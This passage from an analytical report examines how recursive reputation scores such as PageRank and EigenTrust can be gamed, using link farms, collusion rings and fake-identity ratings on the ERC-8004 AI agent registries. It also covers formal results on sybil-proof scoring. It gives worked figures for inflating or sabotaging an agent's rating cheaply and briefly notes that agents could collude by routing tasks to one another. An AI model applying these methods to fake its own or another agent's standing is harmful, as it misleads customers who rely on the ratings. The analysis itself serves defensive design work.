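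Lowering d also weakens honest chains of trust. A chain of three links carries 61 per cent of its undamped weight at d = 0.85, and 12.5 per cent at d = 0.5. Fakes are one link away from the target, so they lose less weight than a distant honest endorser does. To bring the target down to ten times the average, the designer would have to set d to 0.1, and 90 per cent of all standing would then come from the restart.

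Medina and Mosteiro (2018) analyse ranking as a game between rankers and spammers. They judge ranking functions by how well they resist spam and by how much distortion the protection causes. They observe that every well-studied ranking function, including the original PageRank, does badly on at least one of the two.

### Farms that join forces

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also worked out what two farm owners can gain by cooperating. Their formulas give the following multiples of the average for one farm with 100 fakes and another with 300.

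| Arrangement | Target of the smaller farm | Target of the larger farm |
|---|---|---|
| Separate farms | 46 | 138 |
| All fakes link to both targets, which link back to all fakes | 92 | 92 |
| Each farm's fakes link to their own target, and the targets link only to each other | 164 | 178 |

Sharing fakes averages the two targets' scores, so the owner of the larger farm loses. Linking the targets to each other benefits both owners, even though the combined score of all 402 identities stays the same. In the other arrangements, the targets pass part of their score back to the fakes, where it is of no use to the owners. When the targets link to each other, each passes its score to the other and gets much of it back, while the fakes keep only the minimum.

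One attacker can own both farms. With 200 fakes, a single star lifts one target to 92 times the average. Two stars of 100 fakes each, with their targets linked to each other, lift both targets to 86 times the average, giving the attacker a second highly ranked agent while only slightly lowering the first one's score. The links between the targets have the same effect as the self-links that the rules forbid, which is why the figure of 86 appears again.

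Larger alliances can link their targets in a ring or link every target to every other. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina compared these with ten farms of 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000 fakes. In their ring, each target links to the target of the next smaller farm, and the smallest farm's target links to the largest's. Their formulas give these multiples for the two extremes:

| Farm | On its own | In the ring | All targets linked |
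|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 fakes | 460 | 3,584 | 4,152 |
| 10,000 fakes | 4,595 | 4,322 | 5,200 |

The largest farm loses by joining the ring, because the others gain more from it than it gains from them. Its owner could leave, or demand payment for staying. If every target links to every other, all ten farms gain, and the smallest gains most. Members of such an alliance should admit a newcomer only if its farm is at least about as large as their average. If two members have 10 and 20 fake agents, the newcomer needs at least 16.

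An attacker with four farms of 100 fakes each can also choose among 1,606 ways of linking the targets that all maximise their combined score. Depending on the pattern, a single target scores between 32 and 165 times the average. Attackers can therefore avoid regular patterns that would be easy to detect, and decide which agent benefits most. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina expected real spammers to depart somewhat from the best structure to disguise their farms, but not so far that they lose much of the score.

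Alliances also exploit the assumption that agents with high reputations judge others well. Each target's most valuable endorsement comes from another target, whose high reputation comes from fake agents.

### Collusion without fake identities

Certifying every identity would stop the farms, but genuine, separate participants could still agree to endorse one another. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, Carlos Castillo and Vicente López studied this case in *Pagerank Increase under Different Collusion Topologies* (in *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval*, Davison, 2005).

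They looked at the group's combined score. Let p be the share of outsiders' endorsements that goes to the group, weighted by the outsiders' scores, and let s be the share of the group's own endorsements that stays inside it. If the members then stop linking to outsiders, their combined score grows by a factor of

1 + (1 − s)/(p + (1 − d)/d).

For a group with no endorsements from outside or inside (p = s = 0), the factor is 1/(1 − d), or 6.7. A group that already receives many endorsements has less to gain. If members originally favoured the group as much as outsiders did (s = p), the factor is 6.3 at p = 1 per cent, 4.3 at 10 per cent and 1.7 at 50 per cent.

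Baeza-Yates and colleagues tested this on an artificial web of about 106,000 pages with a realistic distribution of links. They sorted the pages by PageRank and divided them into ten segments, each with a tenth of the total score. The lowest segment contained roughly half of all pages, and the highest contained 50. They picked 100 pages from each segment (or all 50 from the highest) and linked each set into a clique, in which every page links to every other. All the pages from the lowest segment moved into the top 10 per cent of the ranking. Pages that started higher gained less.

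In the artificial web, the top 50 pages held a tenth of the total score, so their average score was about 212 times the overall average. By the farm formula, an attacker could match that with a star of about 460 fakes, fewer than one for every 200 existing pages.

Their other test used 310,486 Spanish websites and the three million links between them. The researchers took 242 sites from the directory of an agency that certifies website quality and calculated how collusion among them would change their ranks. Ranks run from 0 (last place) to 1 (first place).

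| Links among the 242 sites | Average rank | Approximate place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 78,000th |
| Existing links | 0.77 | 71,000th |
| Added central site that lists them all | 0.82 | 56,000th |
| Ring | 0.93 | 22,000th |
| Star | 0.96 | 12,000th |
| 5% of the links in a clique | 0.985 | 5,000th |
| Full clique | 0.99 | 3,000th |

A full clique would require more than 58,000 links, but the group got most of the benefit from about ten links per site. Nobody created a fake site, and these sites probably deserved a good rank already. The attack breaks the assumption that links express judgement, and it is easy because adding links takes little effort. A few agents could do the same by routing some of their routine tasks to one another.

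The clique's success is consistent with the proof that a star is best, because Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina maximise the score of one target whose fakes link to nobody else, while Baeza-Yates and colleagues try to raise the score of a whole group. In the artificial web, members also kept their existing links to outsiders, so they needed many internal links to keep most of their score inside the group. In a group of 100 that receives no outside endorsements and whose members each link to seven outsiders, a ring adds one internal link per member, keeps an eighth of the score its members pass on, and raises the group's score by about 12 per cent. A clique adds 99 links per member, keeps 93 per cent, and multiplies the group's score by 4.9.

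### Can the system spot a closed group?

A year earlier, Zhang, Goel and colleagues had proposed a defence in *Making Eigenvector-Based Reputation Systems Robust to Collusion* (2004). To see how easily a group could collude, they took pages with adjacent ranks and replaced each page's outgoing links with links to the pages just above and below it in the ranking. They also proved, according to Baeza-Yates and colleagues, that no form of collusion can multiply a score by more than 2/(1 − d), or about 13, and that the limit is close to 7 if the colluders are a small part of the network.

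This limit can only hold for a group's combined score, although Baeza-Yates and colleagues describe it as a limit on the score of a page. In the star with 100 fakes, the target's score rises by a factor of 310. The combined score of the 101 identities rises by a factor of 6.7 compared with when they all link only to honest agents.

The defence relies on how colluders' scores change with d. Zhang and colleagues found that the scores of colluding pages correlate strongly with 1/(1 − d), as András Benczúr and colleagues explain in the same workshop proceedings. The formula for a closed group suggests why, since the outside inflow adds λ/(1 − d) to the group's total. The system can therefore calculate the ranking at several values of d and look for participants whose scores follow this pattern. It then gives those participants a lower d, so that they pass on less of their score through links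 and more through the restart.

Zhang and colleagues planted colluding groups by hand in a real map of the web, and the method resisted them. In the market of 1,100 identities, reducing d from 0.85 to 0.3 for the target and all its fakes would cut the target's score from 46 times the average to about 5.5 times.

The farm may be harder to find than colluders who multiply real endorsements, because if nobody outside links to the farm, its total share of standing stays at n/N for any d. The target's own score rises with d, but only from 34 to 50 times the average as d goes from 0.5 to 0.99.

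The method may also penalise honest groups. Baeza-Yates and colleagues warn that a test for closed groups can flag pages that have legitimate reasons to link mostly to one another. A company's booking, billing and translation agents would produce a similar pattern if they delegated mainly among themselves.

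## What does the record of manipulation show, from web search to AI agent markets?

Link farms became a business once ranking high in Google's results was worth money. In February 2011, *The New York Times* investigated why J.C. Penney, an American department store chain, had spent months at or near the top of searches as general as "dresses" and "bedding". A consultant working with the newspaper found links to the store on 2,015 pages, many on sites about unrelated subjects such as cars, cameras and snoring. Google then demoted the store by hand, and it dropped from first to 68th in searches for "living room furniture" in about two hours. J.C. Penney denied any part in placing the links and dismissed the firm that ran its search marketing.

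### How Google responded to bought links

Google had already introduced nofollow in 2005, mainly to deter advertising in blog comments. This tag tells search engines not to pass PageRank along a link, so a site can link to a page without vouching for it. That partly restores the premise that links are honest endorsements. But the tag works only if the linker uses it, and someone who sells links has no reason to.

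The Penguin update of April 2012 lowered the rank of sites whose incoming links looked bought or exchanged. Google estimated that it noticeably affected about 3 per cent of searches in English. A company could now lower a competitor's rank by buying bad links to the competitor's site. Later that year Google gave site owners a tool to disown links, and in 2016 it changed Penguin to discount suspicious links instead of demoting whole sites. SpamBrain, a machine-learning system that Google has used since 2018, also looks for sites that buy links and sites that exist to pass them on, and Google cancels the credit from those links.

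Google still uses PageRank, but in a smaller role. Its public guide to its ranking systems lists PageRank among the core ones, though it has changed a lot since the 1990s. Gary Illyes, an analyst at Google, told a conference in 2024 that the company needs very few links to rank pages. In 2025, in the US government's antitrust case against Google, a Google engineer described PageRank as a signal of a page's distance from a known good source, and as one input to a quality score. That description fits a random walk that restarts from trusted seed pages better than one that restarts from any page with equal probability.

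Google could rely less on links because it had other evidence, such as the text of pages and users' clicks. It also sees most of the web, keeps its formulas secret and can override them by hand. An open market of agents may have none of these advantages.

### Citations for sale

Scientific journals have colluded without any fake identities. In 2013 Thomson Reuters, which then published the impact factor, suspended four Brazilian medical journals from its rankings for citation stacking, in which journals cite one another to raise their impact factors. The editors had arranged to publish articles with hundreds of these references. The journals and articles were genuine, but many of the references were included because of the editors' agreement rather than a judgement of the cited work.

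Individual researchers can buy citations too. For *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers* (2025), Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues posed as a fictional scientist and bought 50 citations for $300. *Sneaked references* (2024), by Lonni Besançon and colleagues, found that citations can also be faked without appearing in any article. Publishers send each article's list of references to a central register, which databases use to count citations. For three journals, at least 9 per cent of the references in the register did not appear in the articles, and most of these extra references benefited two authors.

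A bought citation costs $6, much more than a fake rating on the largest public registries of AI agents, which costs between a quarter of a cent and six cents.

### A public registry of agents and ratings

The ERC-8004 standard has been live on Ethereum since 29 January 2026 and defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that its owner can transfer, and a pointer to a file that describes the agent's services. The reputation registry stores feedback. Each record names the agent and the account that rated it, and contains a number and two optional tags for what the number measures. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version of it on the networks they studied.

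The rules about who may rate agents became looser as the standard developed. In the first draft, of August 2025, De Rossi and colleagues required all participants to register as agents, so every rating would have been a link from one registered agent to another. In a later draft, they dropped that requirement, conceded that attackers could still use fake identities to inflate reputations, and expected others to build systems that rate the reviewers. The live version also no longer requires the rated agent's consent. Any account can now rate any agent that it doesn't own or operate by paying a transaction fee.

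Registration grew fast. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 feedback records across 26 blockchains on 3 August 2026. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, reported more than 550,000 identities by October.

Few of these identities belong to a working agent. Xiong and colleagues found a valid registration file listing at least one service for only 3 per cent of agents on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base. (The last two are blockchains compatible with Ethereum but with lower fees.) Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, reports that the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum all registered within eight hours and that ten owners held more than half of them. Mass registration is not necessarily a sign of fraud. On Base, for example, an account associated with Nookplot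 registered 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

### Who paid the reviewers' first fees?

Xiong and colleagues collected every record in the identity and reputation registries on these three networks from launch until 13 May 2026. To find reviewers with a common operator, they traced who first sent each reviewer the network's own currency, who first sent it to that sender, and so on. A new account usually needs some of this currency before it can pay a transaction fee. If two reviewers' chains led back to the same account, the researchers treated both as members of a possible coordinated campaign. They also joined groups across networks when the same address had funded reviewers on more than one. They then removed all feedback from flagged reviewers and checked what remained.

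| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left without feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
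| Median cost of lifting a rating past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Another table in the same paper gives the share of agents without feedback as 15.5, 72.3 and 89.4 per cent, so the figures are less exact than they look. The result for BNB Smart Chain also depends on just 76 accounts that had rated anyone, and 20 of them, all with the same funder, wrote about three-quarters of the network's feedback.

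The last row of the table is the fee for one feedback record, because one is enough for the median agent. The registry stores no overall score. A program that wants one chooses which reviewers to include, and the registry returns their average rating. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating moves the average to any target T if its value is

(n + 1) × T − n × m.

An agent with one rating of 70 needs a second rating of 110 to raise its average to 90, and the registry accepts that rating because it allows numbers up to 10³⁸. A single extreme rating can also sabotage an agent. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero.

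Capping ratings at 100 would help only a little. An attacker would then need 20 ratings of 100 to lift an agent with ten ratings of 70 to an average of 90, which would cost about 8 cents on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues found that on Base, the agents whose payments they could trace had received a median of $0.70, 259 times the cost of the attack.

Very little of the feedback comes with evidence that the reviewer used the agent. About 99 per cent of the records on Ethereum and Base, and all of those on BNB Smart Chain, mention neither a payment nor a task. A reviewer may have paid without mentioning it, so Xiong and colleagues also searched the ledger. On Base, 93.8 per cent of reviewers had never sent anyone the type of dollar payment that x402 uses, and they wrote 94.9 per cent of the feedback. A claimed payment doesn't make a record more credible either. Among the 770 records on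 Base that claimed one, 92.6 per cent came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among records with no evidence. Nobody checks these claims, so a fake reviewer can invent a payment.

### Does a common funder mean a common owner?

Two accounts with the same funder can have different owners. The best-known example comes from airdrops. In an airdrop, a project gives free tokens to its users, and some people open many accounts to collect more. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022) warns that many people get their first currency from an exchange, whose wallet may have funded hundreds of unrelated accounts. A detector may flag these ordinary customers as fakes. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) as funders, but an exchange usually pays out from an ordinary account, and they don't describe a step for removing exchanges. A platform that pays its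 users' first fees would also make those users look like one party.

Adding other evidence should reduce such errors. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) found that traditional models produced many false positives. Its own model did better using features such as when an account first received money for fees, made its first transaction and joined its first airdrop, since fake accounts tend to do these things at about the same time.

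The shared-funder test also misses some groups. One operator on Base used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. The test excludes smart contracts, so it would not have linked these wallets. Xiong and colleagues found the group only by tracing who had operated the contract. An attacker could also avoid the test by withdrawing money from several exchanges.

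The reviewers' behaviour in the largest flagged groups supports the suspicion. On Ethereum, nine accounts with the same funder wrote 90 records about three agents, and 89 per cent of those records gave a score of 100. The 20 accounts on BNB Smart Chain wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, including 6,295 records in a single day.

But coordination is not necessarily fraud. If the flagged reviewers were mostly inflating ratings, removing their feedback should lower agents' scores. Among agents that still had other feedback, the median change was a fall of 11 points on Ethereum, a rise of 9 points on BNB Smart Chain, and almost zero on Base. The group of 20 on BNB Smart Chain usually gave a score of 70, an unlikely score for someone to pay for.

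Some of these reviewers may be automated monitors. In Liu's data on the first 10,000 Ethereum agents, one address wrote 645 of the 980 feedback records. It rated 576 agents, almost always with tags for "liveness" (whether the agent responds) and "trust". Liu concludes that a few automated monitors produced most of the early feedback. If a monitoring service funded several accounts from one budget, the shared-funder test would flag it as a campaign.

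Deliberate inflation is easier to see elsewhere. On Ethereum, the rated agents that a customer is most likely to consider are those with a valid file and a listed service. Flagged feedback had reached 81 per cent of these agents, compared with 26 per cent of all rated agents, and removing it lowered their median score by 16 points. On another network, Celo, Sentinel8004's *We scored every agent. Most failed* describes 1,797 accounts that raised the scores of three agents. Each account had made exactly two transactions, one to receive money and one to give feedback.

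Whether the operator was a cheat or a monitor matters less for a recursive score. A monitor's report that an agent answered a test call is not an endorsement of the agent's work, and the score still counts 20 accounts run by one operator as 20 participants.

### Nine per cent or ninety-three?

In *Most ERC-8004 reputation is manufactured*, TrustAgent also groups reviewers by first funder, but its filter is different and flagged only 8.8 per cent of the feedback in a sample of 150 agents on Base, where Xiong and colleagues had flagged 92.6 per cent. TrustAgent sells scores for agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

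TrustAgent argues that both figures are right. It sampled agents rather than feedback records, and the typical agent has two ordinary reviews. A few huge operations dominate any count of records. By 28 July 2026, one agent on Base had 280,882 feedback records from 62 accounts, three-quarters of the network's total.

That explanation doesn't fit the May data. Xiong and colleagues also counted by agent, and found flagged feedback on 96.2 per cent of the rated agents on Base. No agent in their data had more than 1,552 records, so one agent could not have dominated the total. The two filters probably differ in what they accept as a common funder, and TrustAgent's sample of 498 records is small. The share of coordinated feedback on Base remains uncertain until someone runs both filters on the same records.

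Even simple counts differ between studies. TrustAgent found 27,615 rated agents on Base in July, fewer than the 28,592 that Xiong and colleagues had found in May, although nobody can delete a record from the ledger. For BNB Smart Chain, Jin and colleagues report 11,705 feedback records in August, against 29,444 in May. At least some of these datasets must be incomplete or use different definitions. They are more consistent in showing that feedback is concentrated. Jin and colleagues found 79 per cent of it on Base, which had only 10.5 per cent of the identities.

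### Agents rarely rate agents

A recursive score needs reviewers who have themselves been reviewed. OB-David looked for such reviewers in Ethereum's records up to 9 June 2026 and reported the results in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post on Ethereum's research forum. Most feedback came from ordinary accounts, and agents rarely rated other agents. About 95 per cent of the roughly 34,000 agents had no clients, and only 35 had more than four. OB-David concludes that ERC-8004 works as infrastructure for recording identities and reputations but has not yet become a trust network among agents.

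One reader replied that the network might still exist, since agents could be coordinating and judging one another without recording it on the blockchain. OB-David agreed that this was a serious limit, especially on Ethereum, where high fees discourage feedback, and noted that Base is more active. The analysis has not been repeated on Base.

The records also can't show whether a person or a program wrote a rating. An AI agent can rate others from an account it never registered, so an "ordinary account" isn't necessarily a human's. The later draft of ERC-8004 recommended, but did not require, that agents give feedback from the wallet listed in their registration so that others could recognise them.

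Only registered agents can receive feedback, so an unregistered account can rate others but can never earn the standing that would give its ratings more weight in a recursive score.

### What a recursive score would have to work with

ERC-8004 stores plain ratings and computes no recursive score. The measurements therefore show what input such a score would receive, but not how well it would perform. Some consequences still follow from the network's shape.

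In the extreme case, no agent rates another, and all links run from unregistered accounts to agents. With an even restart, every reviewer then has the same score, because nobody endorses any of them. An agent's rank depends only on how many accounts rated it, with each account's vote divided by the number of agents it rated, so the recursion makes no difference. A fake account that rates one agent adds more to that agent's score than an honest customer who rates ten agents adds to the score of each. TrustAgent reports that 89.6 per cent of the 11,040 reviewers on Base had rated exactly one agent.

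If all fresh starts fall on seeds, the fake accounts lose their influence, but so does every honest reviewer that is not a seed. Only the seeds and the agents that a seed has rated then have any score.

A recursive score would still stop a few accounts from inflating an agent's reputation with huge numbers of reviews. It gives each reviewer a fixed amount to pass on, so the 280,882 records from 62 accounts would count as at most 62 full votes. It would do nothing against reviews spread across many accounts. TrustAgent also reports an agent with 8,518 records from 7,420 accounts. If every account in both groups had rated only its own target, the farm arithmetic would give the second agent more than a hundred times the first agent's score.

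Someone would also have to decide which ratings are endorsements, because the tags have no fixed meaning or scale. On Base, Xiong and colleagues found 764 ratings above 100, of which 730 recorded an agent's revenue. On Ethereum, ratings with the tag "review" mix a five-point scale with a hundred-point one, so a 4 may be high praise or a severe complaint. All 2,946 ratings on Base with the tag "trade" are zero, which could mean failure, "no", or nothing at all.

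Ratings of the same agent on different networks also barely correlate. Across 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between the two scores was 0.05. This provides little evidence that the ratings measure an agent's quality, though nearly all BNB Smart Chain scores were between 90 and 100, which leaves little variation to correlate.

None of these studies runs a recursive score on the registry's data. The explorer described in QuickNode's *Reputation formula (v1.3)* uses a weighted sum, with half of the weight on feedback and a fifth on resistance to fake identities. AVP, another scoring service, says that it runs EigenTrust on ERC-8004 feedback, and that 50 agents vouching only for one another would have no effect on the scores. That second claim, like a similar one from Nookplot, is right if the walk starts only at seeds and no trust from them reaches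 the group, but wrong if the restart is spread evenly.

*Reputation is a graph property, not a number you type*, from a small demonstration project called Pfand8004, explains in more detail how the project made EigenTrust work on such thin data. It covers 34,563 agents, 89 per cent of which have a single reviewer. To connect them, Pfand8004 merges all reviewers that are not registered agents into one participant called "HUMAN", and makes it the seed. It counts each rating only as positive, neutral or negative, which avoids the confusion over scales.

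But the merger lets every new wallet help direct the seed's trust. Suppose the registry contains 1,000 positive reviews of equal weight, and an attacker uses new wallets to add 1,000 more for its own agent. The attacker then directs half of the trust that leaves the seed through reviews. EigenTrust's protection comes from choosing seeds that an attacker can't join, but here anyone can join by paying a transaction fee. Pfand8004 reports no test of its ranking against agents known to be good or bad.

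Pfand8004 adds a deposit because reviews cost little to post. A customer who hires an agent locks up an extra 10 per cent of the fee and gets it back after posting a review, positive or negative. Reviews with a deposit count about three times as much as others. This may bring in more feedback from honest customers, but it costs an attacker almost nothing. An owner who hires its own agent from a second wallet pays the fee to itself and gets the deposit back after posting the review.

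## Can any recursive score be proof against fake identities?

An owner with enough extra wallets can raise an agent's score under a plain vote count or under PageRank with an even restart. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric score, including these two, can prevent this. A symmetric score depends only on the shape of the network, not on the participants' names. Swapping the names of two agents throughout the list of links would swap their scores and change nothing else.

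PageRank with an even restart is symmetric, but EigenTrust isn't, because its scores depend on which participants are named as seeds. *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems* (Tang, 2008) uses "symmetric" differently, for any system that gives all participants the same list of scores. EigenTrust is symmetric in that sense, but the theorem still doesn't apply to it.

### Raising a score and raising a rank

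An attacker may create fake identities to raise its score or its rank. A scoring method is value-sybilproof if adding fakes never gives any of the attacker's identities a higher score than the attacker had alone. It is rank-sybilproof if adding fakes never lets any of the attacker's identities tie or overtake someone who ranked above the attacker.

Rank matters most where customers look only at the top of a list. Value matters where passing a fixed threshold brings a benefit, as in Tang's example of a file-sharing network that doubles the download speed of peers above a certain score. Protecting one does not guarantee protection of the other. An attacker may overtake a competitor by lowering the competitor's score while its own stays the same. Its own score may rise without changing its rank if the scores of those above it also rise.

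### Copying the whole network

The proof uses one attack that works against every symmetric score. Among the four agents in the first example, A links to B and C, B links to C, C links to A, and D links to C. D has the lowest PageRank, 0.038, and C has the highest, 0.394.

Without any action by honest agents, D's owner can register four fakes, A′, B′, C′ and D′, and link them to one another exactly as the originals are linked. The network then consists of two identical halves. Swapping each original's name with its copy's would leave the list of links unchanged, so a symmetric score must give C and C′ the same result. D's owner, who used to rank below C, now controls an agent with the same score as C. Under PageRank, C and C′ would each score 0.197, and D only 0.019.

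This argument doesn't depend on PageRank or on the number of agents. The only exception is a score that never distinguishes between participants, which can't be manipulated but is useless. Tang describes a version of the attack that needs slightly fewer fake identities, because the attacker belongs to both halves and doesn't have to copy itself.

The copying attack needs about as many fakes as the network has members, and it achieves only a tie. But Loiseau's slides state a stronger theorem, that no symmetric score protects rank even if attackers can add just one identity. Under PageRank, if D drops its link to C and exchanges links with a single fake, D's score rises to 0.200, ahead of B at 0.129. With two fakes, D reaches 0.243 and comes first, ahead of C at 0.199.

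### What remains possible

The theorem doesn't show how large the gain is or how many fakes it requires. Two symmetric scores may both be vulnerable even if one takes far more fakes to manipulate than the other. For PageRank, the farm formulas give both numbers. The one-fake version of the theorem guarantees only that one fake is enough in at least one network, not in all of them.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker can copy whatever the score is based on. Payments alone do not prevent this, because an owner can pay itself. A certificate from an authority, or a deposit that the owner forfeits for bad work, is harder to copy. An account's age is also harder to copy, but a score that favours old accounts holds back honest newcomers. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites Friedman and Resnick's analysis of this problem. When people can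 easily replace their pseudonyms, participants have to distrust newcomers, which is inefficient. Friedman and Resnick propose free pseudonyms that their owners cannot replace.

Protecting value alone, so that fakes never raise their owner's score, is easy even for a symmetric score. A designer can rescale any such score to lie between 1 and 2, keeping the order the same, and then divide it by 2 to the power N, where N is the number of participants. Each new fake doubles the divisor, and the links can at most double the attacker's rescaled score, so adding fakes never raises the final score. Because the order is unchanged, the copying attack still produces a tie with the leader. Tang's text at one point presents the theorem as a result about value, but this example shows that it has to be about rank.

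Banning fake identities would not make a symmetric score safe either if the score is also monotonic, meaning that an extra endorsement never lowers the recipient's rank. According to a theorem in Loiseau's slides, no such score can ensure that nobody improves their own rank by misreporting whom they trust.

### Five requirements that lead to PageRank

One way to try to avoid the problem is to start from reasonable requirements and look for a rule that meets them. In *Ranking Systems*, Altman and Tennenholtz (2005) took this approach to PageRank. They listed five requirements, or axioms, and proved that any ranking that satisfies all five must order participants exactly as PageRank does.

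| Axiom | Requirement | Consequence for fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphism | Renaming participants does not affect the ranking | A perfect copy ranks level with the original |
| Self edge | If X ranks at least as high as Y, a link from X to itself puts X strictly above Y, and the order of the others stays the same | Self-endorsement pays |
| Vote by committee | X can endorse its targets through any number of new representatives without affecting the order of existing participants | Passing a vote through fakes does not strengthen it |
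| Collapsing | Two participants that endorse the same targets, and share no endorsers, can merge without affecting the order of the others | Splitting an identity does not help those it endorses |
| Proxy | If k equally ranked participants endorse only X, and X endorses k others, X can drop out and leave each endorser linked to one of the targets | An intermediary adds no standing of its own |

Three of these axioms limit what fakes can do, but the self-edge axiom helps them. Altman and Tennenholtz note that a system that forbids self-links can instead use a version of the axiom in which X links to a new page that links only to X. That page is a link farm with one fake, so the axiom requires the ranking to reward the attack.

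Their theorem covers PageRank without damping, on networks where every participant can reach every other by following links. This version has no restart, so fakes get no score merely by existing, but they can still raise their creator's score. In the three-agent network (A to B and C, B to C, C to A), the scores of A, B and C are in the ratio 2 to 1 to 2. If B keeps its link to C and also exchanges links with one fake, the ratio becomes 2 to 2 to 2. With two fakes it is 2 to 3 to 2, and B has the highest score.

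With damping at d = 0.85, a vote that passes through representatives loses 15 per cent of its strength on the extra step, so vote by committee no longer holds exactly. Isomorphism still holds if the restart is even. It is the same condition as symmetry, the requirement that looks most like fairness. The impossibility theorem depends on this requirement, so the theorem still applies to a designer who drops the self-edge axiom but keeps isomorphism.

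### Scores from one participant's viewpoint

Cheng and Friedman also proved that some asymmetric scores are safe from fakes. A natural way to break the symmetry is to rank the network separately for each participant, starting from that participant's own experience. A copy of the network then no longer looks like the original, because A knows which half it belongs to and has no links to the other. DeFigueiredo, Barr and Wu (2008) also argue for treating trust as personal in *Trust Is in the Eye of the Beholder*.

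One such score is the maximum flow, which treats each link as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust. C's score from A's point of view is the most that could flow from A to C along all routes at once. A simpler score uses the shortest path, so an agent one link away scores 1, an agent two links away scores ½, and so on.

To see how these rules differ, suppose that A in the three-agent network is choosing between B and C, and that B drops its link to C and exchanges links with a fake. The table compares the two rules with the hitting-time score, explained below, and with PageRank when all its fresh starts fall on A. All links have a capacity of 1, and d is 0.85.

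| Score in A's eyes | B before | C before | B after | C after | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank restarting at A | 0.192 | 0.356 | 0.360 | 0.100 | Neither |
| Hitting time | 0.665 | 0.786 | 0.665 | 0.425 | Value |
| Maximum flow | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Value |
| Shortest path | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Value and rank |

Maximum flow protects value because everything that reaches the attacker's identities has to enter through links from outsiders. Those links have the same total capacity whether they all lead to one identity or are divided among several. The fakes can pass the flow among themselves but cannot increase it. In *Anduin*, Ramji and colleagues apply the same idea to a market for agents, using the buyer's own past payments as a limit that no attacker can alter.

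It fails to protect rank because B can reduce the flow to others. Half of C's score came through B, so when B withdraws its endorsement, C falls to B's level. If A had trusted B twice as much, and B had trusted C to the same degree, C would have dropped from 3 to 1, below B's unchanged score of 2. B can also disguise the withdrawal by moving its endorsement from C to a fake that nobody else links to.

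Under the shortest-path rule, B has no such opportunity. If the shortest route to another agent passes through B, that agent is farther away than B and so ranks below it. B can push that agent down further, but cannot affect any agent that ranks above B. Loiseau's slides report the same two protections for PathRank, another path-based rule.

These protections hold only if the attacker cannot create links from honest participants or control the participant whose viewpoint the score represents. Extending a route beyond the attacker, or splitting it into several, must also never make it count for more. A score that counted routes would break the rule against splitting, because B could use one link from A to give a target a hundred routes by setting up a hundred fakes that all link to it.

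Scoring rules that resist fake identities also discard information. Tang points out that the shortest-path rule ignores most of the network. If all of A's contacts endorse one stranger and only one of them endorses another, the two strangers tie because both are two links away from A. Maximum flow uses more of the links, but Ramji and colleagues note that it cannot distinguish between providers whose scores have all reached the buyer's limit.

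### Counting arrivals instead of visits

Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, proposed a score that stays closer to PageRank. PageRank measures how much time the random reader spends at a participant. The hitting-time score measures the chance that the reader gets there at all before the next fresh start. The two are related by

PageRank of j = (1 − d) × hitting-time score of j × V(j),

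where V(j) is the average number of visits to j before the next fresh start, once the reader has arrived.

A participant's own links affect only V(j), because the reader can follow them only after reaching that participant. The target of a farm can raise V(j) from 1 to as much as 3.6 by linking back to its fakes. The hitting-time score omits V(j), so participants cannot raise their own scores by changing their outgoing links.

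Fakes can still help if the reader can start at them. In the market of 1,100 identities with an even restart, the reader reaches the target by starting there or by starting at one of the 100 fakes and following its link. The chance is (1 + 0.85 × 100)/1,100, which is 86 times the score of an agent that nobody endorses. That is less than PageRank's 310, but it does not solve the problem. Liu, Parkes and Seuken similarly found in *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils* that attackers can still benefit significantly from fakes under the global version. They propose a personalised version, in which each participant has its own ranking. If the starting points are fixed in advance and fakes cannot join them, attackers gain nothing from fakes by this route.

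As the table shows, even a fixed starting point does not protect rank. B overtakes C by keeping readers from going on to C. Hopcroft and Sheldon proved, and Tang restates, that an attacker using this tactic cannot overtake anyone whose score is at least twice its own.

To see why, suppose the attacker's score is h and the competitor's is at least 2h. The attacker can divert only readers who reach it before they reach the competitor, and the chance that a reader does so is at most h. The competitor therefore keeps a score of at least 2h − h = h, while the attacker's score stays at h. In the example, C's original score was only 18 per cent higher than B's, so the limit did not protect C.

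### Mixing safe and unsafe scores

A weighted average could combine the information in PageRank with the safety of maximum flow. Tang analysed such averages, with the flow rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If PageRank has weight α, no manipulation can raise an agent's combined score by more than α/2, because fakes cannot give one agent more than half of all PageRank. At α = 0.2, the limit is 0.1. But in a market of 1,000 agents, the average PageRank is 0.001, which contributes only 0.0002 to the combined score. An increase of 0.1 would be 500 times that contribution, so the guarantee has little practical use unless α is tiny.

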